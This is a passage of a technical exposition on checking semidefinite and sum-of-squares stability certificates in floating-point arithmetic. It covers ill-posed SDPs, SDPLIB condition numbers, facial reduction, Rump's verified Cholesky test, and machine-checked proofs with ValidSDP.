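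A real solver may also violate semidefiniteness. The robust model allows for this with a second tolerance, $Z \succeq -\eta I$, but Lasserre and Magron know of no modern solver that lets users set $\eta$. They also leave unexplained why the computed bounds do not seem to exceed the true minimum when the permitted degree is high enough.

The main difficulty for stability certificates is that a proof about a neighbouring problem may not apply to the network being studied. For example, $P = L = r = 1$ is a valid certificate for the neuron with $w = 1$, whose origin is stable, but it is not reliable evidence about the neuron with $w = 1+10^{-9}$. In larger networks, the neighbouring problem may not correspond to any network, because the same $P$ appears in two blocks of $M$ and a residual can alter one block without the other. Similarly, the perturbed polynomial in the Motzkin example contains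 terms of degree 16, although $f$ has degree 6.

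## Problems without a margin

A residual of $10^{-8}$ is harmless if every problem within that distance of the original has a solution. It can produce a false certificate if the original has no solution but a problem within that distance does.

### How far a problem is from having no solution

Take an LMI with one unknown $y$ and a fixed number $\delta$:

$$F(y) = \begin{pmatrix} y & 1 \\ 1 & \delta \end{pmatrix} \succeq 0.$$

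For $\delta = 1$, the choice $y = 2$ gives a smallest eigenvalue of about 0.38, so an error of $10^{-8}$ does not matter. For $\delta = 0$, the determinant is −1 for every $y$, so there is no solution. But the smallest eigenvalue is about $-1/y$ for large $y$, so a solver may accept $y = 10^8$, which violates the inequality by only $10^{-8}$.

These cases differ in their best possible margin, which is the largest $t$ for which $F(x) \succeq tI$ has a solution. *Numerical algebraic geometry and semidefinite programming* (Hauenstein, Liddell and colleagues, 2021) uses an equivalent quantity to sort semidefinite programs into four types.

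| Type | Best margin | Two-by-two example |
|---|---|---|
| Strictly feasible | positive | $F(y)$ with $\delta > 0$ |
| Feasible, not strictly | zero, attained | $\begin{pmatrix} 1 & y \\ y & 0 \end{pmatrix} \succeq 0$, solved only by $y = 0$ |
| Weakly infeasible | zero, approached but never attained | $F(y)$ with $\delta = 0$ |
| Strongly infeasible | negative | $F(y)$ with $\delta < 0$ |

A strongly infeasible LMI has a proof of infeasibility, a matrix $Z \succeq 0$ with $\mathrm{tr}(F_iZ) = 0$ for $i \ge 1$ and $\mathrm{tr}(F_0Z) < 0$. For $\delta < 0$, the matrix whose only non-zero entry is $Z_{22} = 1$ is such a proof. A weakly infeasible LMI has no such proof, but it does have approximate solutions of any desired accuracy. A solver that computes the best margin only to within $10^{-8}$ cannot distinguish the two middle rows of the table from each other, or from problems just above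 and below them.

James Renegar's theory of condition numbers measures how close a problem is to this borderline. The distance to infeasibility is the size of the smallest change to the data, meaning all the given matrices and vectors, that leaves the problem without a feasible solution. Each side of the primal-dual pair has its own distance, $\rho_P$ and $\rho_D$. With $\|d\|$ for the size of the data, the condition number is

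$$C(d) = \frac{\|d\|}{\min\{\rho_P,\ \rho_D\}}.$$

A problem is ill-posed if one of the distances is zero, which makes $C(d)$ infinite.

The distance can be much smaller than the best margin, which is $\delta$ in the example. Suppose the coefficient matrix of $y$ has a small error, so that the lower right entry is $\delta - \eta y$ instead of $\delta$. The determinant $y(\delta - \eta y) - 1$ is largest at $y = \delta/(2\eta)$, where it is negative if $\eta > \delta^2/4$. For $\delta = 10^{-4}$, an error just above $2.5\times10^{-9}$ therefore leaves no solution. Such a small error matters because it is multiplied by $y$, which must be at least $10^4$ even without the error.

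### Ill-posed problems in a standard test collection

SDPLIB is a public collection of 92 semidefinite programs from control, structural design and combinatorial optimisation. In *Behavioral Measures and their Correlation with IPM Iteration Counts*, Freund, Ordóñez and Toh studied 85 of these, leaving out four infeasible problems and three very large ones. They found 32 to be ill-posed: 13 graph-partitioning problems, 6 quadratic-assignment problems and 13 of the 15 control problems named hinf. The equality form has no strictly feasible solution in any of the 32, although the inequality form has one in all 85 of the problems studied.

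The solver rarely flags the difficulty. When Jansson and colleagues ran SDPT3 on the 85 problems with its default settings, it gave seven warnings, two of them on well-posed problems, and none on 27 of the 32 ill-posed problems. Jansson's earlier *VSDP*, a short description of the verification software behind these experiments, reports 32 warnings, 13 of them on well-posed problems, and none on 13 of the ill-posed ones. The solver's version may explain the difference. On either count, a warning is a poor indicator of whether a problem is ill-posed.

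Small residuals don't guarantee an accurate optimal value either. Jansson also ran SDPT3 on the three-by-three problem with optimum $-1+\delta/\epsilon$, this time with $\delta = 10^{-5}$ and $\epsilon = 2\times10^{-5}$. The exact value is −0.5, but SDPT3 returned −0.770 for the primal and −0.646 for the dual, although its largest relative error measure was only $2.3\times10^{-5}$.

### The control problems, and which side they are on

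Whether the hinf problems suggest that LMIs in control usually lack a margin depends on which form of each problem is the control LMI. The inequality form always has a strictly feasible solution here, while the equality form often has none. The published tables do not label which form is the control LMI, but the problem sizes are strong evidence of which it is.

In the inequality form, the number of unknowns equals the number $m$ of equations in the other form. The hinf problems concern H-infinity control, where the designer minimises the worst-case gain from a disturbance to an output. A standard LMI for this has two symmetric matrices of order $k$ and the gain as its unknowns, which makes $k(k+1)+1$ unknowns. For $k = 3, 4, 5, 8$ and 9 this gives 13, 21, 31, 73 and 91, the values of $m$ in the tables of Freund and colleagues. The second control family, control1 to control11, is similar.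 Its values of $m$ include 21, 66, 136 and 1596, which are the total numbers of independent entries in a symmetric matrix of order $n$, a diagonal multiplier matrix of the same order and one scalar, for $n = 5, 10, 15$ and 55. So the control LMI is almost certainly the inequality form in both families.

| Family | Ill-posed | Distance to infeasibility on the LMI side | Condition number |
|---|---|---|---|
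| hinf1–15 | 13 of 15 | $4.7\times10^{-6}$ to $8.3\times10^{-2}$ | infinite except for hinf2 and hinf9 |
| control1–11 | none | $2.5\times10^{-2}$ to $0.10$ | about $10^6$ to at most $4\times10^8$ (control1–10) |

The hinf LMIs thus do have a margin, if sometimes a small one, and Jansson and colleagues proved that each has a strictly feasible solution. What their ill-posedness affects is the optimum. If the equality form has no strictly feasible solution, the near-optimal solutions of the LMI form an unbounded set. Hauenstein and colleagues give a two-by-two example, which in inequality form is to minimise $y_1$ subject to

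$$\begin{pmatrix} y_1 & 1 \\ 1 & y_2 \end{pmatrix} \succeq 0.$$

Every positive $y_1$ is feasible with $y_2 = 1/y_1$, but $y_1 = 0$ is not. SDPT3 returned $y_2$ around $10^4$ and MOSEK returned $y_2$ around $10^6$, but these values show only where each solver stopped.

A user who accepts a gain slightly above the best one may therefore still get a valid certificate, even in an ill-posed hinf problem. Proving that no much better gain exists is harder. Jansson and colleagues obtained no finite bound for this purpose on any of the 32 ill-posed problems. They also failed on one well-posed problem, which they identify as hinf8, but the table of Freund and colleagues lists hinf8 as ill-posed, and the exception should be hinf9. The solver's output still needs checking, since SDPT3 stopped on hinf13 and hinf15 with relative errors of 0.07 and 0.11.

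The control1–11 problems are well-posed but have very large data. The distance to infeasibility of control10, relative to the size of its data, is between about $3\times10^{-9}$ and $6\times10^{-8}$, which is roughly the default tolerance of an interior-point solver. VSDP's guaranteed accuracy for this family was correspondingly low, at best about $10^{-4}$.

### Where stability problems lose their margin

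The commonest cause is the objective. Minimising a gain or a contraction rate pushes the matrix to the boundary of the cone, as it did for the single neuron. Sometimes the best rate is not even attainable. For the linear system

$$x^+ = \begin{pmatrix} a & 1 \\ 0 & a \end{pmatrix} x, \qquad 0 < a < 1,$$

the weights $P = \mathrm{diag}(1, p)$ certify the rate $a + 1/\sqrt p$, which comes as close to $a$ as one likes. But no $P$ certifies the rate $a$ itself, because the system's powers grow like $k a^{k-1}$. Getting within $10^{-4}$ of $a$ with such weights takes $p = 10^8$, and a solver told to minimise the rate will keep increasing $p$ until rounding stops it.

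Marginally stable modes remove the margin whatever the objective. Suppose the linear system $x^+ = Ax$ has a direction $v$ with $Av = v$, as any integrator does, since it adds up its inputs and keeps the total. Then

$$v^\top(A^\top PA - P)v = 0$$

for every $P$, so the matrix in the Lyapunov inequality $A^\top PA - P \preceq 0$ is always singular. If rounding moves the eigenvalue from 1 to $1 + 10^{-16}$, no positive definite $P$ satisfies the inequality. Feedback normally moves this eigenvalue inside the unit circle, but an LMI for a neural controller may not take that into account. If the LMI allows every activation slope between 0 and 1, it also covers the case where all slopes are 0 and the controller does not react to the state at all. It must then certify the uncontrolled plant, integrator included. Local slope bounds that stay away from 0 avoid this.

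Redundant states cause trouble in two ways. First, if a model stores two coordinates whose difference never changes, that difference is a mode with eigenvalue 1, even though nothing in the physical system corresponds to it. Second, the model may contain a state that the input cannot reach and that decays on its own, $x_2^+ = ax_2$ with $|a| < 1$. In an LMI for the gain from input to output, the entry $P_{22}$ can then grow without limit and without raising the gain. The set of near-optimal solutions is unbounded, so the equality form has no strictly feasible solution and the problem is ill-posed. Removing the unreachable state fixes this.

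Sum-of-squares encodings often impose implicit linear equations on the Gram matrix. If a polynomial $p(x) = \beta(x)^\top G\,\beta(x)$ with $G \succeq 0$ is zero at some point $x_0$, then $G\beta(x_0) = 0$, so every admissible $G$ is singular whenever $\beta(x_0) \neq 0$. A Lyapunov function is zero at the equilibrium by definition. If the equilibrium is the origin and the list $\beta$ contains the constant monomial 1, the row and column of $G$ for that monomial must therefore be zero. Leaving out the monomial 1 removes this degeneracy, but degeneracies caused by zeros away from the origin cannot be removed so simply.

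### The equilibrium itself

The decrease of a Lyapunov function also vanishes at the equilibrium, and whether this matters depends on how one checks the decrease. For a linear system and a quadratic $V(x) = x^\top Px$, the decrease is $x^\top Qx$ with a fixed matrix $Q$. This is zero at the origin, but $Q$ can still be positive definite with a comfortable margin, because the LMI in effect divides out the factor $\|x\|^2$.

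Interval arithmetic applied directly to $\dot V$ does not divide out the factor that vanishes at the origin. For example, $\dot V = -x^2 + x^3$ is negative for all non-zero $x < 1$. On the box $[-h, h]$, $x^2$ has the interval $[0, h^2]$ and $x^3$ has $[-h^3, h^3]$, so the interval for $\dot V$ is $[-h^2-h^3,\ h^3]$. This contains zero for every $h$, and subdividing the box does not help, because one of the smaller boxes always contains the origin. On $[h, 2h]$, which excludes the origin, the upper bound is $-h^2 + 8h^3$, which is negative for $h < 1/8$.

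Hu, Liu and Wang (2026) meet this problem in *Learning Neural Controllers for Nonlinear Systems from Data*, where they train a neural controller together with a neural Lyapunov function. Their verifier splits the state space into boxes and uses interval arithmetic on each, so they cut out a ball of radius $\sigma$ around the origin and treat it separately. Outside the ball, they require $\dot V \le -\varepsilon\|z\|^2$, where $z$ is the rescaled state. At the edge of the ball, this leaves a margin of only $\varepsilon\sigma^2$, or $10^{-5}$ for $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\sigma = 0.01$. Shrinking the ball reduces the region that needs a separate local argument but makes the interval check harder.

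Inside the ball they linearise the closed loop as $\dot z = A_{\mathrm{cl}}z + g(z)$ and solve an SDP for a quadratic function $z^\top Pz$. If all eigenvalues of $A_{\mathrm{cl}}$ have negative real parts, $Q = -(A_{\mathrm{cl}}^\top P + PA_{\mathrm{cl}})$ can be positive definite, and the decrease satisfies

$$\frac{d}{dt}\,z^\top Pz \le -\big(\lambda_{\min}(Q) - K\|z\|\big)\|z\|^2,$$

where $K$ depends on $P$ and on a bound for the second derivatives of the closed loop. The inequality guarantees decrease for $\|z\| < \lambda_{\min}(Q)/K$. For the two arguments to join up, the ball must also fit inside a level set of $z^\top Pz$ within this region, which requires

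$$\sigma < \frac{\lambda_{\min}(Q)}{K}\sqrt{\frac{\lambda_{\min}(P)}{\lambda_{\max}(P)}}.$$

The SDP is easy to verify because it has a margin. The weak point is $K$, which Hu and colleagues set to the largest second derivative found at densely sampled points in the ball. The true maximum over the ball may be larger, so the local part of the certificate is not rigorous without a proved bound, for instance from interval arithmetic applied to the second derivatives.

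### Are polynomial proofs always degenerate?

Monniaux (2009), in *Fatal Degeneracy in the Semidefinite Programming Approach to the Decision of Polynomial Inequalities*, argues that lack of margin is the normal case for a wide class of polynomial proofs. The Positivstellensatz, a theorem of real algebraic geometry, states that if a system of polynomial inequalities has no real solution, an algebraic identity proves it. For inequalities $P_i \ge 0$, one looks for sums of squares that multiply the $P_i$ and their products and add up to −1. A solution of the system would make this sum non-negative, which is impossible. For example, $y^2 - 2 \ge 0$ and $1 - y^4 \ge 0$ contradict each other because

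$$\Big(\tfrac23 + \tfrac{y^2}{3}\Big)(y^2-2) + \tfrac13(1-y^4) = -1.$$

Such proofs can show, for instance, that no step of a program leaves a given set of states. Finding the multipliers means solving an SDP in equality form.

Monniaux's argument is geometric. If the set of solutions has an interior, every solution there has a ball of other solutions around it, and small errors do no harm. If it has none, it lies in a plane or a smaller subspace, and a floating-point computation will almost never hit this exactly, just as no binary floating-point number equals 2/3. More precision makes the miss smaller but does not remove it. In one small example, a diagonal block of the matrix is

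$$\begin{pmatrix} 7+\alpha_2 & \alpha_1-5 \\ \alpha_1-5 & -7-\alpha_2 \end{pmatrix} \succeq 0.$$

The diagonal entries give opposite inequalities, so $\alpha_2 = -7$, and then $\alpha_1 = 5$. Neither SDPA nor DSDP, another interior-point solver, could approximate this unique solution.

Monniaux substitutes $y = 3a + b + 1$ into the system above to show that real proof searches behave this way. The SDP then has three unknowns, and all its solutions satisfy $-9\alpha_1 + \alpha_2 = -10$. It has an exact solution, $(2, 8, 79)$, but both solvers stopped because their steps became too small. Numerical solving worked after $\alpha_2$ was eliminated using that equation.

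The example proves less than Monniaux's conclusion that the approach is impractical. The original system in $y$ alone has a proof with a margin:

$$\Big(\tfrac32 + y^2\Big)(y^2-2) + \tfrac32(1-y^4) + \tfrac12 + \tfrac{y^2}{2} + \tfrac{y^4}{2} = -1.$$

Every coefficient required to be non-negative is positive, and the corresponding matrices are positive definite. The degeneracy comes from the substitution, which uses two variables to describe one quantity. The degree-four terms in the identity can then cancel only if the quadratic part of the first multiplier is a multiple of $(3a+b)^2$, whose matrix has rank one. Monniaux supports the word "general" with examples rather than a theorem. The examples do show that a harmless-looking change of variables can destroy the margin, and redundant variables of this kind are common in models of programs and controllers.

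### Correct values without a proof

A solver can return wrong values for a degenerate problem without visibly failing. Waki, Nakata and Muramatsu (2012), in *Strange behaviors of interior-point methods for solving semidefinite programming problems*, studied a polynomial optimisation problem in one variable and the sequence of SDPs that should bound its minimum from below. Standard solvers reported values that converged to the polynomial's true minimum, although the true optimal values of the SDPs are significantly lower. SDPA-GMP, a version of SDPA that computes with many more digits, handled the problem correctly.

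The solver has, by luck, given the minimum of the polynomial, but it has not given a proof, because the sum of squares it seems to have found does not exist. The mechanism resembles the one Lasserre and Magron described for the Motzkin polynomial, where the residual supplied the missing terms. Muramatsu and Waki bound this effect in *A Perturbation Theorem on Polynomial Optimization and Its Extensions*. For a polynomial in $n$ variables with minimum $f^*$ on a compact set, a suitable small perturbation of size $\epsilon$ gives an SDP whose value lies between $f^* - \epsilon$ and $f^* + \epsilon(n+1)$, provided that the permitted degree is large enough. Lasserre and Magron left open why the computed bounds do not visibly exceed the true minimum. The theorem bears on this question because it limits any excess to a tiny amount, at most $\epsilon(n+1)$.

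### Facial reduction

The systematic remedy for a missing interior is facial reduction, which Borwein and Wolkowicz introduced. It replaces the semidefinite cone by the smallest face of the cone that contains all feasible matrices. A face here is again a cone of semidefinite matrices, but of smaller order. Hauenstein and colleagues illustrate the method with the problem of minimising $x_{11}$ subject to

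$$X = \begin{pmatrix} x_{11} & x_{12} & x_{13} \\ x_{12} & 0 & (1-x_{11})/2 \\ x_{13} & (1-x_{11})/2 & x_{33} \end{pmatrix} \succeq 0.$$

If a diagonal entry of a positive semidefinite matrix is zero, the rest of its row is zero too. So $x_{12} = 0$ and $x_{11} = 1$, and the minimum is 1. The dual problem has optimal value 0, which leaves a duality gap of 1 that could not occur if either problem were strictly feasible.

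A tiny residual changes the answer completely. If the middle entry is $10^{-8}$ instead of 0, then $x_{11} = x_{12} = x_{13} = 0$ and $x_{33} = 2.5\times10^7$ is feasible, and the minimum drops from 1 to 0. Facial reduction deletes the second row and column and leaves

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & x_{13} \\ x_{13} & x_{33} \end{pmatrix} \succeq 0,$$

which is strictly feasible. The minimum is still 1, and now small errors no longer matter.

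In general, the method looks for a non-zero matrix $Z \succeq 0$, built as a linear combination of the constraint matrices, for which the constraints imply $\mathrm{tr}(ZX) = 0$. Since $Z$ and $X$ are both positive semidefinite, $ZX = 0$, so the columns of every feasible $X$ lie in the null space of $Z$. The method then substitutes $X = UYU^\top$, where the columns of $U$ span that null space, and solves for the smaller matrix $Y \succeq 0$. If the new problem still has no strictly feasible solution, the method repeats the step. In the example, $Z$ has a single non-zero entry, $Z_{22} = 1$.

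Finding $Z$ is also a semidefinite problem, and the reduction depends on the exact null space of $Z$. A floating-point solver might return a $Z$ with an eigenvalue of $10^{-9}$. If the true eigenvalue is zero and the user treats it as positive, the reduction removes feasible matrices. If the true eigenvalue is positive and the user rounds it to zero, the smaller problem may still be degenerate. The user therefore has to decide whether a computed number is exactly zero, which is the same difficulty that made the original problem hard. Hauenstein and colleagues reduce the risk by raising the precision during the computation, but they still find null spaces by numerical linear algebra. Monniaux objects that computing the enclosing subspace exactly is at least as hard as solving the problem exactly, because when the solution set is a single point, the enclosing subspace is that point.

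That objection applies when nothing is known about the subspace in advance. In stability problems, the user often knows the subspace from the model. An integrator gives the vector $v$ with $Av = v$, and a known zero $x_0$ of a polynomial gives the null vector $\beta(x_0)$. If these vectors have rational entries, the user can do the reduction in exact arithmetic before calling the solver.

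## Testing positive definiteness in floating-point arithmetic

When a certificate has a margin, one can prove it valid in ordinary floating-point arithmetic, using one matrix factorisation and a proved bound on the factorisation's rounding errors. The standard results concern positive definite matrices, so for the recurrent certificate one tests $M \prec 0$ by checking that $-M \succ 0$.

### Why a computed eigenvalue proves nothing

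A positive computed value for the smallest eigenvalue of $A=-M$ does not by itself prove that $A$ is positive definite. A numerical library routine in effect returns the eigenvalues of a nearby matrix $A+E$, where $\|E\|$ is about the unit roundoff times $\|A\|$ times a factor that grows with the order of the matrix, so each eigenvalue can be off by as much as $\|E\|$. If $A$ has norm 1 and the routine returns $10^{-17}$, the true value may well be negative. A result of $10^{-10}$ is better evidence, but it becomes a proof only with a proved upper bound on $\|E\|$, which the usual routines do not supply.

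Rounding also enters earlier, when a program assembles the matrix. Take the one-neuron network with $w = 0.9$, $P = L = 1$ and the claimed rate $r = 0.9$. Then

$$-M = \begin{pmatrix} r^2 & -w \\ -w & 1 \end{pmatrix},$$

which is exactly singular, because the computer stores $r$ and $w$ as the same number. In double precision, however, the rounded product $r \cdot r$ exceeds the exact square by about $1.3\times10^{-17}$. The assembled matrix is therefore positive definite, with a smallest eigenvalue of about $7\times10^{-18}$. Even a perfect eigenvalue routine would return a positive number here, although the exact matrix has the eigenvalue zero.

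### Cholesky factorisation

A Cholesky factorisation writes a symmetric matrix as $A = R^\top R$, where $R$ is upper triangular. It computes the entries of $R$ column by column from

$$r_{ij} = \frac{1}{r_{ii}}\Big(a_{ij} - \sum_{k<i} r_{ki}r_{kj}\Big) \ \text{ for } i<j, \qquad r_{jj} = \sqrt{a_{jj} - \sum_{k<j} r_{kj}^2}.$$

In exact arithmetic, the numbers under the square roots are all positive if and only if $A$ is positive definite. If one is negative, the routine stops and reports failure.

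With rounding, Cholesky factorization can finish on a matrix that has a negative eigenvalue. Let $A$ be the symmetric seven-by-seven matrix with ones on the diagonal and, above the diagonal, zeros everywhere except in the last column, which contains $2^{-27}$ five times and then $1-2^{-53}$. The last step subtracts the squares of these six entries from 1. Each of the first five squares is $2^{-54}$, and subtracting it from 1 in double precision gives 1 again. Subtracting the sixth leaves $2^{-52}$, so a routine that works in this order finishes with $r_{77} = 2^{-26}$. The exact difference is slightly below $-2^{-54}$, and the smallest eigenvalue of $A$ is about $-2.8\times10^{-17}$.

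### Rump's theorem

The remedy is to make the matrix slightly worse before factorising it. Rump (2006), in *Verification of Positive Definiteness*, proved how much worse is enough. Let $A$ be a symmetric matrix of order $n$ whose entries are floating-point numbers, let $u$ be the unit roundoff and let $\eta$ be the smallest positive number of the format, $2^{-1074}$ in double precision. Define

$$c = \frac{(n+1)u}{1-2(n+1)u}\,\mathrm{tr}(A) + 3n\big(2n+\max_i a_{ii}\big)\eta.$$

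The test subtracts at least $c$ from every diagonal entry of $A$ and runs an ordinary floating-point Cholesky factorisation on the result. If the factorisation runs to completion, $A$ is positive definite.

The proof works backwards from the computed factor $R$, whose columns are $r_1, \dots, r_n$. Leaving aside underflow, which the $\eta$ term covers, rounding analysis of the formulas above gives

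$$|a_{ij} - r_i^\top r_j| \le \gamma\,\|r_i\|\,\|r_j\|, \qquad \gamma = \frac{(n+1)u}{1-(n+1)u}.$$

The formula for the diagonal entries also limits the length of each column, $\|r_j\|^2 \le a_{jj}/(1-\gamma)$. The norm of the error matrix $A - R^\top R$ is therefore at most

$$\gamma\sum_j \frac{a_{jj}}{1-\gamma} = \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\mathrm{tr}(A),$$

which is the first term of $c$. The matrix $R^\top R$ is positive semidefinite whatever errors went into $R$, because $z^\top R^\top R z = \|Rz\|^2$. So if the factorisation of $A$ finishes, no eigenvalue of $A$ lies below $-c$. Now apply this to the matrix with the lowered diagonal. Its trace is smaller, so the same $c$ is still large enough, and its eigenvalues all exceed $-c$. Adding $c$ back to the diagonal raises them above zero.

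The bound depends only on the dimension and the diagonal of $A$, so the user does not need a condition number. It also holds for any order of summation, so the user can call an existing library routine. However, the proof assumes that every operation rounds to nearest in one working precision. Hardware that switches to a lower-precision format inside matrix products would violate this assumption.

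For matrices with ones on the diagonal, the constant has these values:

| Order $n$ | $c$ in double precision | $c$ in single precision |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $1.2\times10^{-14}$ | $6.6\times10^{-6}$ |
| 100 | $1.1\times10^{-12}$ | $6.0\times10^{-4}$ |
| 1,000 | $1.1\times10^{-10}$ | $6.0\times10^{-2}$ |

In double precision, $c$ is far below the tolerance of an SDP solver even for a matrix of order 1,000. In single precision, the test subtracts 0.06 from every diagonal entry of a matrix of that order, so it can succeed only if the matrix has a comparatively large margin of positive definiteness.

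A factorisation takes about $n^3/3$ arithmetic operations. For a network of 1,000 neurons, $-M$ has 2,000 rows, so the test needs about 2.7 billion operations, which take a laptop about a second. Computing $c$ and adjusting the diagonal add almost no time. In Rump's timings on large sparse matrices, the whole verification took less than 1% longer than the factorisation alone.

Two refinements help when the simple constant is too large. If the diagonal entries differ widely in size, one can replace $A$ by $DAD$, where $D$ is a diagonal matrix of powers of two chosen to bring the diagonal of $DAD$ close to 1. Multiplying by powers of two causes no rounding error, and the scaling does not affect definiteness. For sparse matrices, one can count the products each entry of $R$ needs instead of assuming the maximum. On Rump's test matrices, the simple formula overestimated the sharper bound from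 the proof by a median factor of 241, and a count based on the positions of the non-zero entries reduced this to 22. Rump's routine `isspd`, in the MATLAB toolbox INTLAB, uses both refinements.

Rump also proved the converse result that if one adds a slightly larger constant to the diagonal and the factorisation still breaks down, $A$ has at least one negative eigenvalue. With both tests, a user can prove that a matrix is positive definite or that it is not positive semidefinite, except when the smallest eigenvalue lies in a narrow band around zero. By shifting the diagonal and repeating the tests, Rump enclosed the smallest eigenvalues of the test matrices to a median of more than seven digits. The method could not determine the sign of the smallest eigenvalue for two matrices of order 90,449, where the band was wider than the eigenvalue.

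### The procedure for a recurrent network

The theorem concerns a stored matrix, whereas the contraction certificate concerns the exact matrix

$$-M = \begin{pmatrix} r^2P & -W^\top L \\ -LW & 2L-P \end{pmatrix},$$

whose entries the computer usually has to round. Rump covers this case with a second constant. Suppose $A$ is the assembled matrix and the entries of $-M$ differ from those of $A$ by at most the entries of a non-negative matrix $E$. The eigenvalues then differ by at most $\|E\|$, so it is enough to subtract $c + \|E\|$ instead of $c$. The complete check has four steps:

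1. Assemble $A$ in floating-point arithmetic and bound the error of each entry. No entry involves more than two roundings, so $3u|a_{ij}|$ is a safe bound unless a product underflows. Interval arithmetic gives such bounds automatically.
2. Compute an upper bound $e$ on $\|E\|$. The largest row sum of $E$ will do.
3. Subtract $c + e$ from each diagonal entry, rounding downwards.
4. Run Cholesky. If it finishes, $-M$ is positive definite.

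Step 4 also proves that $P$ is positive definite, because $r^2P$ is a diagonal block of $-M$. The multipliers are then positive too. The user still has to make sure that $r < 1$, that $L$ is diagonal and that the stored $P$ is exactly symmetric. Solvers sometimes return a matrix whose upper and lower triangles differ in the last digits, and copying the upper triangle onto the lower one before the check fixes this.

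For dense matrices of order 2,000 with entries of size 1, $e$ is below $10^{-12}$ while $c$ is about $4\times10^{-10}$, so the assembly errors hardly matter. The matrix $E$ can also cover weights known only approximately, such as those printed to four decimals in a paper. A successful check then certifies every network whose weights lie within the stated accuracy. The check is only a sufficient test, because deciding exactly whether all symmetric matrices in such a range are positive definite is NP-hard.

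### One neuron again

Let $w = 0.9$, $P = L = 1$ and $r = 0.95$. The assembled matrix is

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.9025 & -0.9 \\ -0.9 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Only the upper left entry involves rounding, with an error of at most $2^{-54}$, so $e \approx 5.6\times10^{-17}$. For $n = 2$ and trace 1.9025, the constant $c$ is about $6.3\times10^{-16}$. The sum $e + c$ is below $10^{-15}$, so subtracting $10^{-15}$ from both diagonal entries is enough.

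The factorisation gives $r_{11} \approx 0.95$ and $r_{12} \approx -0.947$. The number under the last square root is $1 - 0.8975 = 0.1025$, so $r_{22} \approx 0.32$. The routine finishes, which proves that the network contracts at rate 0.95. The smallest eigenvalue of $-M$ is about 0.05, and the test needed only $10^{-15}$ of that margin.

For $r = 0.9$, the upper left entry is 0.81 and the other entries stay the same. After the subtraction, $r_{12}^2 = 0.81/(0.81-10^{-15})$, which is about $1 + 1.2\times10^{-15}$. The number under the last square root is then about $-2.2\times10^{-15}$, and the factorisation breaks down. The claim is still true, since $|w|$ is the network's exact contraction rate. The test fails because the matrix is singular, and Rump's converse is also inconclusive. The slightly weaker claim with $r = 0.9 + 10^{-14}$ can be proved, because the smallest eigenvalue is then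 about $10^{-14}$ and the factorisation finishes.

This check rejects the false certificate that an SDP solver could accept for $w = 1+10^{-9}$ and $r = 1$. The smallest eigenvalue of $-M$ is $-10^{-9}$, which in magnitude is more than a million times the rounding allowance, so the factorisation fails even after the constant is added to the diagonal. This proves that the candidate $P = L = 1$ is invalid. In a larger network, such a failure would rule out only the candidate, because other multipliers might still certify the same rate.

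### Sum-of-squares certificates

For an SOS certificate, Cholesky can show that the Gram matrix $G$ is positive definite, but $\beta(x)^\top G\,\beta(x)$ usually differs slightly from the polynomial $p$ being certified. Roux handles this by showing that a nearby matrix reproduces $p$ exactly and is still positive semidefinite.

Let $s$ be the order of $G$, and let $d$ be the largest absolute difference between a coefficient of $p$ and the corresponding coefficient of $\beta^\top G\beta$. Several entries of $G$ can contribute to one coefficient. For instance, with $\beta = (1, x, x^2)$, the coefficient of $x^2$ is $G_{22} + G_{13} + G_{31}$. Spread each coefficient's error evenly over the entries that contribute to it, and call the resulting matrix of corrections $E$. Then

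$$p(x) = \beta(x)^\top (G+E)\,\beta(x)$$

holds exactly, and no entry of $E$ exceeds $d$ in absolute value. The norm of $E$ is therefore at most $sd$. If $G - sd\,I$ is positive semidefinite, so is $G+E$, and $p$ is a sum of squares. Nobody has to compute $E$.

The user first checks that every monomial of $p$ occurs among the products of entries of $\beta$, since otherwise no correction could supply it. The user then computes an upper bound on $d$ in interval or rational arithmetic, because the residual that the solver reports was computed with rounding, and finally applies Rump's test to $G - sd\,I$. The whole check takes on the order of $s^3$ operations, usually far fewer than the solver needed to find $G$. For $s = 100$ and $d = 10^{-8}$, the allowance $sd$ is $10^{-6}$, about a million times Rump's constant, so almost all of the margin that the test requires covers the solver's residual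 rather than rounding in the factorisation.

Stability certificates often combine several unknown polynomials. A typical condition has the form $q = \sigma_0 + \sigma_1 g$, where $g$ is a known polynomial, $q$ depends on the Lyapunov function, and $\sigma_0$ and $\sigma_1$ must both be sums of squares. One can keep the returned Lyapunov function and $\sigma_1$ exactly as stored, define $p = q - \sigma_1 g$, and test $p$ as above. The Gram matrix of $\sigma_1$ needs only the plain Cholesky test, because no other condition fixes the coefficients of $\sigma_1$.

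### Three outcomes

The family $p(x) = x^4 - ax^2 + 1$ is an example. With $\beta = (1, x, x^2)$, the order is $s = 3$.

For $a = 1.9$, the matrix

$$G = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & -0.97 \\ 0 & 0.04 & 0 \\ -0.97 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

reproduces $p$ and has the smallest eigenvalue 0.03. If a solver returns this matrix with coefficient errors of $10^{-8}$, the test subtracts $3\times10^{-8}$ and succeeds with room to spare.

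For $a = 2$, the polynomial is $(x^2-1)^2$. Its zeros at $x = \pm1$ leave only one admissible Gram matrix, which is singular. Any matrix the solver returns is therefore too close to the boundary of the cone to pass the test, even though the polynomial is a sum of squares.

The statement is false for $a = 2 + 10^{-8}$, since $p(1) = -10^{-8}$, but a solver may still return the Gram matrix $G$ of $(x^2-1)^2$. An eigenvalue test alone would accept $G$, but the residual test rejects it because $G - 3\times10^{-8}I$ has a negative eigenvalue.

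Roux describes the three cases geometrically. The matrices that reproduce $p$ exactly form a plane, and the solver's $G$ lies close to it. The test checks a small region around $G$, just large enough to guarantee that it reaches the plane. If the whole region lies inside the semidefinite cone, some matrix in it is a valid certificate. If part of the region lies outside the cone, either $G$ is too close to the boundary or the plane misses the cone altogether. The test fails in both situations, so a failure is no evidence that $p$ takes negative values. Proving that it does requires a point where $p$ is negative, such as $x = 1$ in the last example.

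### A machine-checked version

Users of these tests still need to trust the error analysis and the program that carries it out. ValidSDP removes most of this need. It is a library for Coq (now called Rocq), a proof assistant in which a small core program checks every step of a proof. The user states a polynomial inequality with rational constants, optionally assuming other polynomial inequalities, and a single command tries to prove it.

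A separate library, OSDP, searches for the certificate outside Coq. It turns the inequality into a semidefinite program, calls CSDP, MOSEK or SDPA, and passes $\beta$ and $G$ back to Coq. A bug in OSDP or the solver can make the proof attempt fail, but it cannot make Coq accept a false inequality.

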